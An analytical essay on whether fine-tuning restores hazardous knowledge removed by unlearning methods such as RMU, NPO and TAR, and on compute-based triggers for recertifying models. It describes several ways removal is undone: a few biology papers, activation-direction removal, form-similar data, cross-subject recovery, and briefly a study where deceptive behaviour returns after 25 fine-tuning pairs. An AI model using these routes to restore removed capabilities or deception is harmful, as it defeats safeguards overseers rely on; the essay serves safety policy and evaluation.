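*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) says in its abstract that fine-tuning on "10 unrelated examples" can recover most hazardous capabilities from a model unlearned with RMU.

The experiments used three altered versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the published RMU model. The second was made with NPO, combined with further training on text covering knowledge the model should keep. The third was trained to refuse questions about hazardous biology using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one response over another. Here it taught the model to prefer a refusal over the right answer. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology.

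| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 10 examples | Share of the lost accuracy that returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

The claim about RMU is therefore numerically right. Fine-tuning lowered the models' MMLU scores by less than 2 points, and with 1,000 examples all three recovered fully. Three passes over ten examples of at most 1,024 tokens each come to only about 31,000 tokens at most, roughly what Che and colleagues used in their single training step.

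The ten examples were general biology papers from WMDP's retain set. Łucki and colleagues call this data unrelated because it doesn't contain the knowledge being tested, which is a sensible criterion for ruling out that the model simply learned the answers. But the papers are still about biology, unlike a law firm's contracts, so the result belongs with the experiments on harmless text about the removed subject and is only weak evidence about fine-tuning on contracts. For the NPO and DPO models, the researchers had also turned the papers into multiple-choice questions, so those two models were also trained on the format of the test.

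Łucki and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which is much closer to what people usually mean by unrelated data. They show those results only as curves on charts, and all the numerical fine-tuning scores they report come from data on the removed subject.

In another attack, they removed the direction in which unlearning had shifted each layer's activations, without changing any weights. The RMU model then scored 64.7%, as high as the original model. It still scored 53% to 55% when they estimated the direction without using the original model. Since the RMU model could answer these questions without training on the ten biology papers, it is very unlikely to have learned the answers from them.

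NPO resisted the same attack better, reaching 45.1%, and Łucki and colleagues see signs that it removes knowledge more deeply. But it also lowered MMLU accuracy more, to 52.1% before any fine-tuning, compared with 57.1% for RMU and 58.1% for the original model.

### Fine-tuning on Wikipedia

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, report that fine-tuning on truly unrelated data restores less of the removed knowledge. They mainly study a different flaw, which is that unlearned models tend to do worse on harmless questions that mention a word from the removed subject. When they replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, the score of Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU fell from 56.8% to 47.3%, while the original model's score didn't fall. A customer whose chatbot had this problem would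 probably try to fix it by fine-tuning.

In an appendix, Dang and colleagues fine-tuned nine unlearned models on WikiText. Three had been unlearned with RMU or a variant of it, and the other six with NPO, a simplified form of NPO, or DPO. They report that the models stayed "substantially below the base model performance" on both biology and cybersecurity. Like Łucki and colleagues, they show the WikiText results only on a chart and give no number for the partial recovery.

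Several things could explain why ten biology papers did so much and Wikipedia so much less:

- **Training settings.** These can be ruled out, at least for learning rate and number of passes. Both groups trained adapters of the same size, at the same learning rate, on one example at a time, with three passes through the data.
- **Removal method.** This explains little in the case of RMU. Both groups applied it to Zephyr-7B, and the unlearned models started from similar biology scores, 29.9% and 28.0%. The NPO models are harder to compare because the two groups trained them differently.
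- **Number of steps.** With one example at a time and three passes, ten examples give 30 steps. More steps on Wikipedia might restore more, but a shortage of steps can't be the whole explanation when 30 were enough with biology papers.
- **Data.** This is the most likely explanation.

A plausible reason why fine-tuning on Wikipedia would restore little is that Dang and colleagues had used WikiText as the retain set during unlearning, as Li and colleagues did when they introduced RMU. The retain loss protects that text, so the unlearned model still predicts Wikipedia articles about as well as it did before. Fine-tuning changes weights only to reduce errors, and the model makes few additional errors on these articles. It does badly on biology papers because RMU also disrupts how it processes text near the removed subject, and the quickest way to reduce those errors is to repair the disrupted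 layers.

If that is right, WikiText is an unusually easy test, since few companies will fine-tune on the retain set itself, which didn't include contracts or customer emails. Still, RMU lowered Zephyr's score by only about a point on MMLU, which covers many subjects such as law and history, so the method seems to affect most other subjects very little. I expect contracts to behave more like Wikipedia than like biology papers, but neither group tested similar data.

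The evidence is mixed. Dang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Doshi and Stickland as another case in which fine-tuning on unrelated tasks restored removed knowledge. Dang and colleagues' remedy for the COVID-19 problem adds random noise to the model's activations on kept text during unlearning. They found that it generally let more knowledge return after fine-tuning on Wikipedia. A developer who uses it could make a model more pleasant to use but also make its removed knowledge easier to restore by accident.

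After removing both biology and cybersecurity knowledge, they fine-tuned the models only on the hacking texts from WMDP's forget set, and the biology scores recovered too. Fine-tuning only on the biology texts likewise restored the cybersecurity scores. Like Deeb and Roger's runs across MMLU subjects, this suggests that a single obstacle was blocking everything the developer had removed. A computer security firm fine-tuning a model for its own work could therefore restore biology knowledge by accident and not think to test for it.

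### Sentences of the same form

Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too much attention to the subject of the fine-tuning data. In their experiment, training a model on questions about other authors' names restored the names of ten unlearned authors better than training it on questions about the ten authors' lives. In one comparison, 23 training steps on the other authors' names restored 80% of the missing names, while 23 steps on the ten authors' lives restored none.

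As a control, Yoon and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to a model trained without data on the ten authors. It never produced any of their names, so the names can't have come from the fine-tuning data.

They measure similarity of form by counting edits:

Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

Here d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and |s| is the length of a text. "Lamp" becomes "lamb" with one substitution in four letters, so their similarity is 0.75. The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, and the questions about the ten authors' lives averaged 0.23.

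To find out why form mattered, Yoon and colleagues looked inside the unlearned models in two ways. They compared the average activations at the last token of each set of questions, and found that those for the other authors' names pointed in much the same direction as those for the missing names. They then compared gradients. A gradient is the list of weight changes that would most quickly raise a model's error on some text, and training moves the weights the opposite way. For a small training step of size η on the fine-tuning data, the error on the missing names changes by about

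ΔL_target ≈ −η · (g_target · g_tune)

where g_target and g_tune are the gradients for the missing names and for the fine-tuning data, and the dot between them multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the error on the missing names falls, even though those names appear nowhere in the data. The gradients for the other authors' names were much better aligned with the target than those for the ten authors' lives, and the better-aligned data also restored more names.

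The alignment seems to come from what unlearning had suppressed. Each answer consists of stock phrasing, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by a name. Yoon and colleagues divided the model's average error on the phrasing by its average error on the name. This ratio rose steadily during unlearning, as the model mostly lost the ability to produce the stock phrasing.

They checked this by giving the unlearned model the stock phrase that begins the sentence. The model then supplied the correct name about 90% of the time, without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on other authors' names had presumably worked by teaching the model to begin the sentence that way again.

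Their remedy is to vary the wording before unlearning. They had GPT-4o rewrite each question in several ways, then discarded rewrites that changed the meaning or were too alike. This lowered the similarity between the removed questions and the fine-tuning questions from 0.45 to 0.22. With gradient ascent, no names returned once unlearning had run for 50 steps, and supplying the stock phrasing no longer produced them either. Unlearning also needed fewer steps and did less damage. The model's average score on the other invented authors was 0.31 instead of 0.16, though that is still poor for material it was supposed to keep. Rewrites from Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, worked nearly as well.

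The researchers also found that after they unlearned a model by changing all its weights, fine-tuning it with an adapter restored the names faster than full fine-tuning did, even though training an adapter takes less compute.

### Whether form matters for hazardous knowledge

Invented authors are a convenient test, but the questions about them are unusually uniform, and the model had learned about the authors in a recent fine-tune. Yoon and colleagues also ran three experiments on knowledge from original training, and each has weaknesses.

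They removed trivia about Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B with gradient ascent, then fine-tuned it on similar questions about other fictional worlds, such as the date of Frodo Baggins's birthday. GPT-4o graded the model's answers to ten Harry Potter questions, and the grades rose strongly, sometimes above their level before unlearning. This is the paper's closest example to a real accident, because somebody building a fantasy quiz could easily fine-tune a model on such questions. Fine-tuning on passages about Harry Potter raised the grades only a little, even though the passages contained full or partial answers to five of the ten questions. But Llama-2-7B had no chatbot training, so practice at answering questions would probably have improved its grades anyway. This may explain why some grades ended up higher than before unlearning.

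The experiment closest to hazardous knowledge used WMDP's biology and cybersecurity texts. The researchers applied gradient ascent to Zephyr-7B and tested whether it could recall a few paragraphs from a review of enzymes that help regulate blood pressure. The review is in WMDP's forget set, though its material on these enzymes is ordinary biochemistry. They fine-tuned the model on sentences from the review, replacing the key terms with absurd ones but keeping the grammar intact. After about 24 steps, the model answered the test questions almost as well as it had before unlearning. Fine-tuning on nonsense questions in the same form as the test questions restored less.

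This is some evidence that the form of the removed text matters more than the form of the test. But it doesn't separate the effect of form from that of subject, because the altered sentences still named the enzyme and described it acting on something in the body's cells. The test also had only five questions, and the researchers didn't report the models' accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions.

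They also re-examined BLUR, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues later published with others. BLUR's results had suggested that fine-tuning restores more knowledge when the data is closer to the removed subject. Yoon and colleagues noticed that the datasets differed in size, so models had trained for more steps on some than on others. When they trained models for the same number of steps on each dataset and took the best result during training, general biology data often restored almost as much as background written for specific WMDP questions. On the Harry Potter benchmark, even "Lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use as filler, restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

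They attribute this to form as well, but their similarity scores are weak support. For WMDP, similarity to the biology and cybersecurity texts that the researchers had removed was 0.22 for closely related text, 0.21 for general biology and 0.18 for mock Latin. Mock Latin scored almost as high as English biology, so the measure isn't capturing much about sentence structure. The recovery score counts how much of the original model's wording reappears, so it also rises when a damaged model merely becomes fluent again. Hu and colleagues had found that gibberish restored nothing on multiple-choice questions.

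The experiment is strong evidence that the form of the fine-tuning data can drive recovery when the removed material follows a rigid pattern. The evidence is at best suggestive for hazardous biology, which developers usually remove using scientific papers in varied prose. If the finding does carry over, fine-tuning on scientific papers about any subject, including geology or materials science, might restore the removed knowledge. None of the three studies tested this.

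### What screening by subject would miss

Yoon and colleagues point out that if a company offering fine-tuning through an API screened uploaded data only for the removed subject, it would miss data that is similar only in form. The company could hardly reject every question that begins "What is the full name of", because too many legitimate customers would need to use such questions.

A screen misses more when it defines the subject narrowly. The ten examples in Łucki and colleagues' experiment would pass a narrow screen because they came from the retain set, which leaves out papers on hazardous topics. A screen for any biology would catch them, but it would also catch data from hospitals and drug companies. If the model had also lost cybersecurity knowledge, the screen would need to cover computing too, since fine-tuning on hacking texts restored biology knowledge. A certificate should therefore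 list every subject the developer removed from the model, including those outside the certificate's scope.

Even the broad screen would let through the questions about Frodo Baggins. Whether that matters for hazardous knowledge depends on the unsettled question of form, so it is too early to call subject screening useless. Screening by subject probably catches the data most likely to restore knowledge, but it gives no assurance about other data.

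### Refusals and knowledge

Accidental restoration is easy to confuse with a better-known problem, which is that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a chatbot's training to refuse dangerous requests. Łucki and colleagues cite 2023 work by Qi and colleagues as showing that this happens easily. A removal certificate, however, covers whether the model has the knowledge to answer such requests, not whether it refuses them.

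Evidence that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals can't be counted as evidence that it restores removed knowledge. Suppose a model has truly lost its knowledge of dangerous viruses, and fine-tuning on customer emails then weakens its refusals. The model will try to answer a dangerous question and get it wrong. The developer has lost a safeguard, but the certificate stating that the knowledge was removed is still true.

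It can be hard to tell from a test score whether a model has lost knowledge or only learned to refuse. The DPO model in Łucki and colleagues' experiment had only learned to refuse, yet it scored 27.9% on WMDP biology, slightly below the RMU model. An assessor who relied on that score would have certified it. The researchers had trained the DPO model on multiple-choice questions like those in the test, so an ordinary chatbot's refusals might not lower the score as much. Reading the model's activations partway through the network showed that it still had the knowledge. They revealed the right answer to about half the questions, compared with 32% for the RMU model.

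A removal method should at least be harder to undo than refusal training. In Yoon and colleagues' tests on the invented authors, models trained to refuse recovered nearly all the names within a few steps, while models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recovered fewer. Łucki and colleagues also found NPO harder to undo. Fine-tuning restored 66% of the lost accuracy after NPO and 80% after refusal training. But it restored 92% after RMU, which was designed for hazardous knowledge.

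### How reliable accidental restoration is

Fine-tuning on harmless text about the removed subject quite reliably restores multiple-choice accuracy in models unlearned with RMU, at least in those with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A hospital or university biology department that fine-tunes such a model on text from its field is likely to see this happen.

Fine-tuning on data about other subjects can restore removed knowledge, but not reliably. Models fine-tuned on Wikipedia text stayed well short of their original scores. The near-complete recoveries came from data that copied the form of the removed material, or from hazardous text on another subject that the developer had removed at the same time. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts will probably not restore all of the model's hazardous biology knowledge. It might restore some, and a gain of a few points could make the certificate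 false if the model had only just passed its assessment.

That estimate for the law firm is based on experiments that only loosely resemble the firm's situation. All three studies tested only models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, not models that a company or hobbyist had fine-tuned for its own purposes. Real runs often mix subjects and formats and may last thousands of steps, which could restore more knowledge than the short experiments did, or less, as with the overtrained models in Hu and colleagues' work.

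## Removal methods that resist fine-tuning

The experiments so far mostly restored knowledge that RMU and similar methods had hidden, so a defender of the one-third criterion could blame the methods. Under this argument, if developers removed the knowledge properly, fine-tuning on a few hundred examples would not restore it, and exempting small fine-tunes from recertification would do no harm.

Researchers have tried to make removal last by training the model against simulated attacks, by keeping the subject out of the original training data, and by training a newly initialised model to imitate an unlearned one.

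### Training against simulated fine-tuning

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, the only one of eight methods that resisted tampering in Che and colleagues' comparison. TAR begins with ordinary unlearning, which pushes the activations for each hazardous token towards a random vector. This step alone lowered Llama 3 8B's score on WMDP biology from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 61.6% on average.

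The second stage is a loop of 750 rounds. In each round, the software fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures at intervals how uncertain the attacked model still is about hazardous text. It then goes back to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them in the direction that would have left the attacked model more uncertain. The aim is to find a starting point from which fine-tuning makes no progress. In symbols, the loop minimises

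λ_TR · (average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ))) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR falls as the attacked model becomes more uncertain about hazardous text. L_retain penalises errors and internal changes on ordinary text, and the two λs set the balance.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried maximising the attacker's prediction error instead of its uncertainty, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then quickly fell.

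They tested the result with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject, most of them 500 steps long. In the table, general knowledge means MMLU excluding subjects related to the removed one.

| Subject | No removal | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, no removal → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
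| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR clearly resisted these attacks better than RMU, but the biology version lost about 30% of the model's general knowledge, after correcting for guessing. A smaller λ_TR kept the general score at 62.5%, but attacks then raised the biology score to 39.9%. TAR also takes a fair amount of computing. It runs 750 rounds of 64 steps, or 48,000 simulated steps, nearly 100 times as many as a typical attack in the tests.

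Fine-tuning would still work for most ordinary customers. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biology version on economics texts, its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But they warn that fine-tuning on data containing some of the removed subject could make the whole model perform poorly. A hospital, for example, might end up with a broken model, though this would be safer and much easier to notice than a model that had regained the removed knowledge.

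### Attacks that the developers hadn't tried

The post-attack figures are averages, but an attacker needs only one attack that works. TAR was less reliable against attacks that used adapters or some learning rates that the simulated attacks hadn't covered. An earlier version also failed against attacks that fine-tuned the model first on text about knowledge it was meant to keep and then on hazardous biology, which raised the score to 58.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the training loop, and the score then reached only 29.7%. This is encouraging, but they had to find the attack before they could fix the weakness.

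Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR and representation noising, another method from Che and colleagues' comparison. They found that small changes to the tests could make both much less effective. One change was to reorder the attacker's training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced the problem to a software library that had overridden their random seeds, so their tests had reused orders from training. After they fixed it, the protection held for 500 steps in every order they tried, but between 500 and 1,000 steps it depended on the order.

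This complicates a compute trigger, because two people could fine-tune the same model on the same examples, with the same settings and compute, and only one of them might restore the knowledge.

The formula for compute doesn't include the learning rate. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports tests of several well-known unlearning methods on WMDP biology. Some slowed relearning, but only at low learning rates, and none prevented it once the researchers had tried enough rates.

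Other work from 2026 has the same weakness, that a method looks strong until someone changes the test:

- In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), which uses the invented authors of the TOFU benchmark, some models resisted fine-tuning on text they were meant to keep. They returned most of the removed content when the attacker also had some of the removed text.
- *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) concerns a behaviour rather than knowledge, but it shows how suddenly resistance can give way. After fine-tuning on ten pairs of examples, one hardened model was deceptive in about 4% of tests. After 25 pairs the figure was about 85%.
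- *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents a method called BECON. After fine-tuning on up to 60 hazardous samples, a Zephyr-7B model unlearned with NPO alone scored 63% on WMDP biology, and one that also used BECON scored 36%. That is a real improvement, but 60 samples is a very small test.

Researchers also disagree about sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains the model so that small changes to its weights don't undo the unlearning. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), cites a report that NPO with SAM matches TAR's robustness with much less compute. Xiao and colleagues found that SAM helped only sometimes, and often weakened the model's other abilities when it did.

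Li and colleagues suggested that companies that keep their weights private repeat the unlearning after each fine-tune, and there is now a way to do this with little compute. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), no method, including the paper's own, K-FADE, resisted 200 steps of fine-tuning with eight examples per step. But adding K-FADE's original weight changes to the fine-tuned model lowered its WMDP biology score, even after fine-tuning on hazardous papers.

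### Leaving the subject out of the training data

All these methods start from a model that has already learned the hazardous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to prevent a model from learning it. This isn't strictly unlearning, but a certificate that a model lacks certain knowledge could equally cover a model trained this way.

A language model first extracted 6,178 technical terms from the WMDP papers on hazardous biology. Software then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. The strict filter deleted every such document, which removed about 8% of the main training data. The looser filter passed these documents to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. In a test on labelled papers, the term search caught 98% of the hazardous ones.

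O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with filtered data and some without. They had noticed that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model has to rate each answer separately, without seeing the other options.

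| Training data | Multiple choice without giveaways | Answers rated separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Strict filter, then looser filter in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

A model that learned from fine-tuning only to pick the longest answer would score 46%, which is too low to explain the largest recoveries in Che and colleagues' comparison.

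To test resistance, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on WMDP's 24,453 hazardous papers for two passes. This took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, or 0.055% of the 550 billion used in the original training. They report "substantial resistance", more than ten times what earlier methods had achieved, but show the scores only as curves. They also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text. The filtered models' biology scores didn't change, but circuit breaking, which disrupts activations much as RMU does, quickly stopped working. Long training on unrelated data can therefore undo some kinds of removal, and filtering seems to avoid the problem.

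The result supports the view that small fine-tunes restore knowledge a model once had rather than teach it something new. Che and colleagues needed at most 33,000 tokens of harmless text for a large recovery. The filtered models resisted about 9,000 times as many tokens of hazardous text, presumably because there was little to recover. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differed.

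One reason for caution is that the unfiltered model knew little hazardous biology itself, so the filter had only about 8 to 12 percentage points to remove. The models were also small and had no training as chatbots, and the researchers filtered only one subject. When they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology papers, the models' scores often went up. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers made it easier for the models to exploit clues in the questions, which means a rising score doesn't always show that a model has learned the facts.

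The researchers also found that a filtered model could answer questions about the relevant passage when they gave it the text. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. The certificate would still be true, because the knowledge came from the passage and not the weights, but people might feel safer than they should.

The filtering takes no more than 0.83% of the compute used for training, but it has to happen before training. A developer who has already trained a model would need to start again, using a little over 100% of the original compute.

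### Copying the behaviour into new weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked for a removal method that needs less compute than retraining from scratch. They first asked whether a model that behaves as if it had never learned a subject is as hard to teach that subject as a model that never learned it.

Researchers trained a small model on English and Korean, and an "oracle" model on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave almost the same outputs on both English and Korean text. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A new model with random weights, trained to imitate the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

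Two models can give nearly identical answers and still differ greatly in how easily fine-tuning restores the removed knowledge, so an assessor cannot tell them apart by comparing outputs alone.

It also suggests a remedy, because distillation passes on only what a model shows in its outputs. A developer can unlearn a subject in the usual way and then train a new model on the unlearned model's outputs. The new model learns the useful abilities but not the knowledge that remained in the old weights. Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the model maximally uncertain about the removed subject, and all three became harder to undo.

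To save compute, they also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it entirely. Their method, UNDO, mixes its weights with random noise:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is the noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with both α and β at 1 noise replaces the old model entirely. The developer then trains the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one until it recovers its useful abilities. More damage made the removed knowledge harder to restore by fine-tuning, but the model then took more training to repair.

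At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained without the unwanted data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. Lee and colleagues count compute in training steps, but each distillation step must also run the model being imitated. By the usual estimate, this adds two operations per parameter to the normal six, so the true saving may be smaller.

The models were fine-tuned for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates, and the reported results are from the rate that restored the most knowledge. In the Korean experiment, this fine-tuning used 8 million tokens, on a model originally trained on 2 billion. A second experiment removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction, and it used 2 million tokens on a model trained on 100 million. SAM and representation noising lost much of their effect under the same attacks. "Resistance" here means that the model could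 still learn the subject, but about as slowly as one that had never seen it.

The result for hazardous knowledge was weaker. On Gemma 2 2B (about 2 billion parameters), UNDO made WMDP knowledge harder to restore but lowered MMLU by 4.88 points, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training, as they distilled on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the original amount. When they increased the damage to the level used for Korean, the model's MMLU score fell to chance. A large developer could afford to train for longer, and many already distil their models to make them cheaper to run, so unlearning first would cost them little extra. Nobody has yet tried this on a large model, though, and the best results for distillation come from models with 300 million parameters or fewer.

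### How far the tests reach

The table compares these budgets with the one-third criterion. TAR's share is calculated assuming 32 sequences of 512 tokens per step and 15 trillion tokens of original training, and Gemma's is calculated assuming 40 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step.

| Method | Fine-tuning in the tests | Share of original training | How far below one third | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
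| TAR, 8 billion parameters | 500 steps, about 8 million tokens | 0.00005% | 600,000 times | 48,000 simulated steps and, for biology, about 30% of general knowledge |
| Filtering, 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million tokens | 0.055% | 600 times | Up to 0.83% extra compute, but only when training from scratch |
| UNDO, WMDP, 2 billion parameters | 500 steps, about 20 million tokens | 0.001% | 33,000 times | 0.015% of the original tokens, and 4.88 points on MMLU |
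| UNDO, Korean, 100 million parameters | 8 million tokens | 0.4% | 80 times | 60–80% of retraining at full strength |
| UNDO, arithmetic, 300 million parameters | 2 million tokens | 2% | 17 times | 60–80% of retraining at full strength |

The defender's reply is partly right. A few hundred examples would probably not restore hazardous biology knowledge in a filtered model like those O'Brien and colleagues built, so the argument against compute triggers is much weaker for such models. But the one-third criterion also exempts runs hundreds of times larger than any they tested. They consider 305 million tokens "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning, and think anyone able to run 100 steps could cheaply run thousands more. Their whole attack took about 17 hours on two chips.

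The percentages may also overstate how well filtering resists fine-tuning, because nobody knows how resistance scales. A filtered model trained on 15 trillion tokens would withstand about 8 billion tokens of fine-tuning if resistance grows in proportion to the original training, but only 305 million if it stays at a fixed number of tokens, which is about 16,000 times less than one third of the original training. A fixed number seems more likely, since the number of papers someone needs to read to learn virology doesn't obviously depend on how much else they have read.

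The criterion would fail even if removal were perfect, because a model with no knowledge of a subject can still learn it. A modifier could train a filtered model on about 183 billion tokens, one third of 550 billion, without voiding its certificate. That is enough to cover the entire collection of hazardous papers 1,200 times, compared with the 1,000 presentations per fact in Allen-Zhu and Li's longer runs. Repeating the same papers that often might damage the model in other ways, but the modifier could mix in other text and still have plenty of tokens to spare.

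O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable documents to run out before compute does. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. This scarcity makes filtering more useful against someone who lacks the documents, but it doesn't support a limit on compute, because such a limit applies regardless of what the documents are about.

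The criterion also treats strengthening a removal more strictly than undoing one. A downstream modifier who used UNDO at full strength to make removal last would lose the certificate, because this takes well over a third of the original compute, while someone who undid a weak removal by fine-tuning on 33,000 tokens would keep it.

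## Other triggers and what each would catch

A compute threshold is one possible recertification trigger. A certificate could also end when the weights change, when fine-tuning exceeds what the removal withstood in testing, or when the modified model behaves differently. This section compares the triggers by applying each one to the same four modifications.

Suppose a developer has used RMU to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training, and an assessor has certified the result. Four companies then modify it:

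- A shop fine-tunes it on 300 customer-service conversations.
- A hospital fine-tunes it on 300 harmless biology texts.
- A publisher continues its training on 6 trillion tokens of material unrelated to biology, using 40% of the original compute.
- A phone maker rounds its weights to 4 bits.

The shop and the hospital both use 512-token examples and go through them three times. Each run processes 460,800 tokens, about one part in 33 million of the original training.

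On the evidence so far, the hospital would probably restore much of the model's score on WMDP biology, and the shop would probably restore little. The phone maker's copy might gain a few points. The publisher's run is the hardest to predict because no experiment with unrelated data has been nearly as long. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia undid a removal method similar to RMU.

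Under a compute fraction, the certificate ends when a modification uses more than a set share of the original compute. Under an any-change rule, it ends when any weight changes. Under a measured budget, the assessor tests how much fine-tuning the removal withstands and divides that amount by a safety margin. The certificate ends when a modifier exceeds the result. A behaviour trigger compares the modified model's answers with the certified model's. A hybrid ends the certificate if the compute exceeds a threshold or a review finds a serious risk.

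The table shows which modifications each trigger would send for reassessment.

| Trigger | Shop | Hospital | Publisher | Phone maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above one third of the original | No | No | Yes | No |
| Compute above one part in 50 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any change to the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measured budget, easily reversed removal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
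| Measured budget, resistant removal | No | No | Yes | No |
| Behaviour: broad abilities | Probably not | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
| Behaviour: score on the removed subject | Probably not | Probably | If the score rises | If the score rises |
| Hybrid of compute and risk review | Probably not | Depends on the review | Yes | Probably not |

The row for a resistant removal describes a different model. The hospital's fine-tune would probably not restore that model's removed knowledge, so "No" is the right answer.

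### What a compute threshold does well

The one-third criterion exempts the shop and perhaps thousands of other companies whose fine-tunes are equally harmless. It requires no hazardous test material, and an inspector can check it from records. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a law journal article from December 2025, Hacker and Holweg think compute alone is inadequate but still value it as a clear line that makes compliance predictable. They point out that alternatives such as benchmark scores or parameter counts are crude too.

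The criterion also gives a sensible result for the publisher. Nobody can read 6 trillion tokens to check that none concern biology. The run would take about 160,000 hours on a single H100 at the speed assumed earlier, so a reassessment would cost little in comparison.

Using a lot of compute can therefore be sufficient reason to reassess a model, but making it a requirement is a mistake because that exempts the hospital, whose run was small.

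Correcting that mistake requires another rule to distinguish the shop from the hospital, because the criterion exempts the shop only by exempting every small run. The new rule needs to be nearly as easy to apply. A lower compute threshold wouldn't work, since both companies used exactly the same amount of compute.

### Ending the certificate when any weight changes

The any-change rule is the easiest to check, because anyone with the model can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one on the certificate. The rule is also the only trigger in the table certain to catch the phone maker, unless the assessor has already tested the 4-bit version and listed it.

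The fingerprint should cover the values of the weights rather than the bytes of the file. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists some changes that can't affect how a model behaves, including storing the same weights in a different format and running the model on different chips with the same output. It would be a nuisance if either change ended the certificate.

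The any-change rule's main problem is the number of reassessments it requires. If, for example, 1,000 companies fine-tuned the model in a year and only the 50 that used biology texts restored the knowledge, the rule would require 1,000 reassessments, 950 of them needless. The one-third criterion would require none and miss all 50 restored models.

The rule may also be unworkable for open-weight models, because people can download the weights, fine-tune them and publish the result without telling anyone. Hacker and Holweg note that the original provider often won't know about a fine-tune. Conscientious companies would pay for reassessments while others ignored the rule.

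A weaker version avoids the enforcement problem: the certificate would cover only the weights it lists, so nobody would have to report anything. But most of the copies people use would then have no certificate. The shop's model would have the same status as the hospital's, and buyers might learn to ignore a missing certificate because the reason was usually harmless.

### A budget based on measured resistance

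To set a budget, the assessor would attack the model with fine-tuning runs of increasing length, using several datasets and learning rates. If T is the smallest number of tokens that raised the score above the passing mark, and m is the safety margin, the budget is

B = T / m

Che and colleagues largely restored the removed knowledge in some models with 33,000 tokens of harmless text. A tenfold margin would give those models a budget of 3,300 tokens, or about six examples, so almost any fine-tuning would end the certificate. An assessor who measured resistance that low might reasonably refuse to certify the model at all.

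O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did much better, resisting fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous papers. If their scores stayed below the assessor's passing mark, the same margin would allow about 30 million tokens. The shop and the hospital could then fine-tune without a reassessment, and only the publisher would need one. Developers would also have a commercial reason to use better removal methods, because their customers could fine-tune a certified model more.

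The assessor does most of the work and does it once. Modifiers only have to count tokens, but they would need to include tokens from earlier fine-tunes by other people, which requires each modifier to pass on its records. The assessor would still have to test quantised copies separately.

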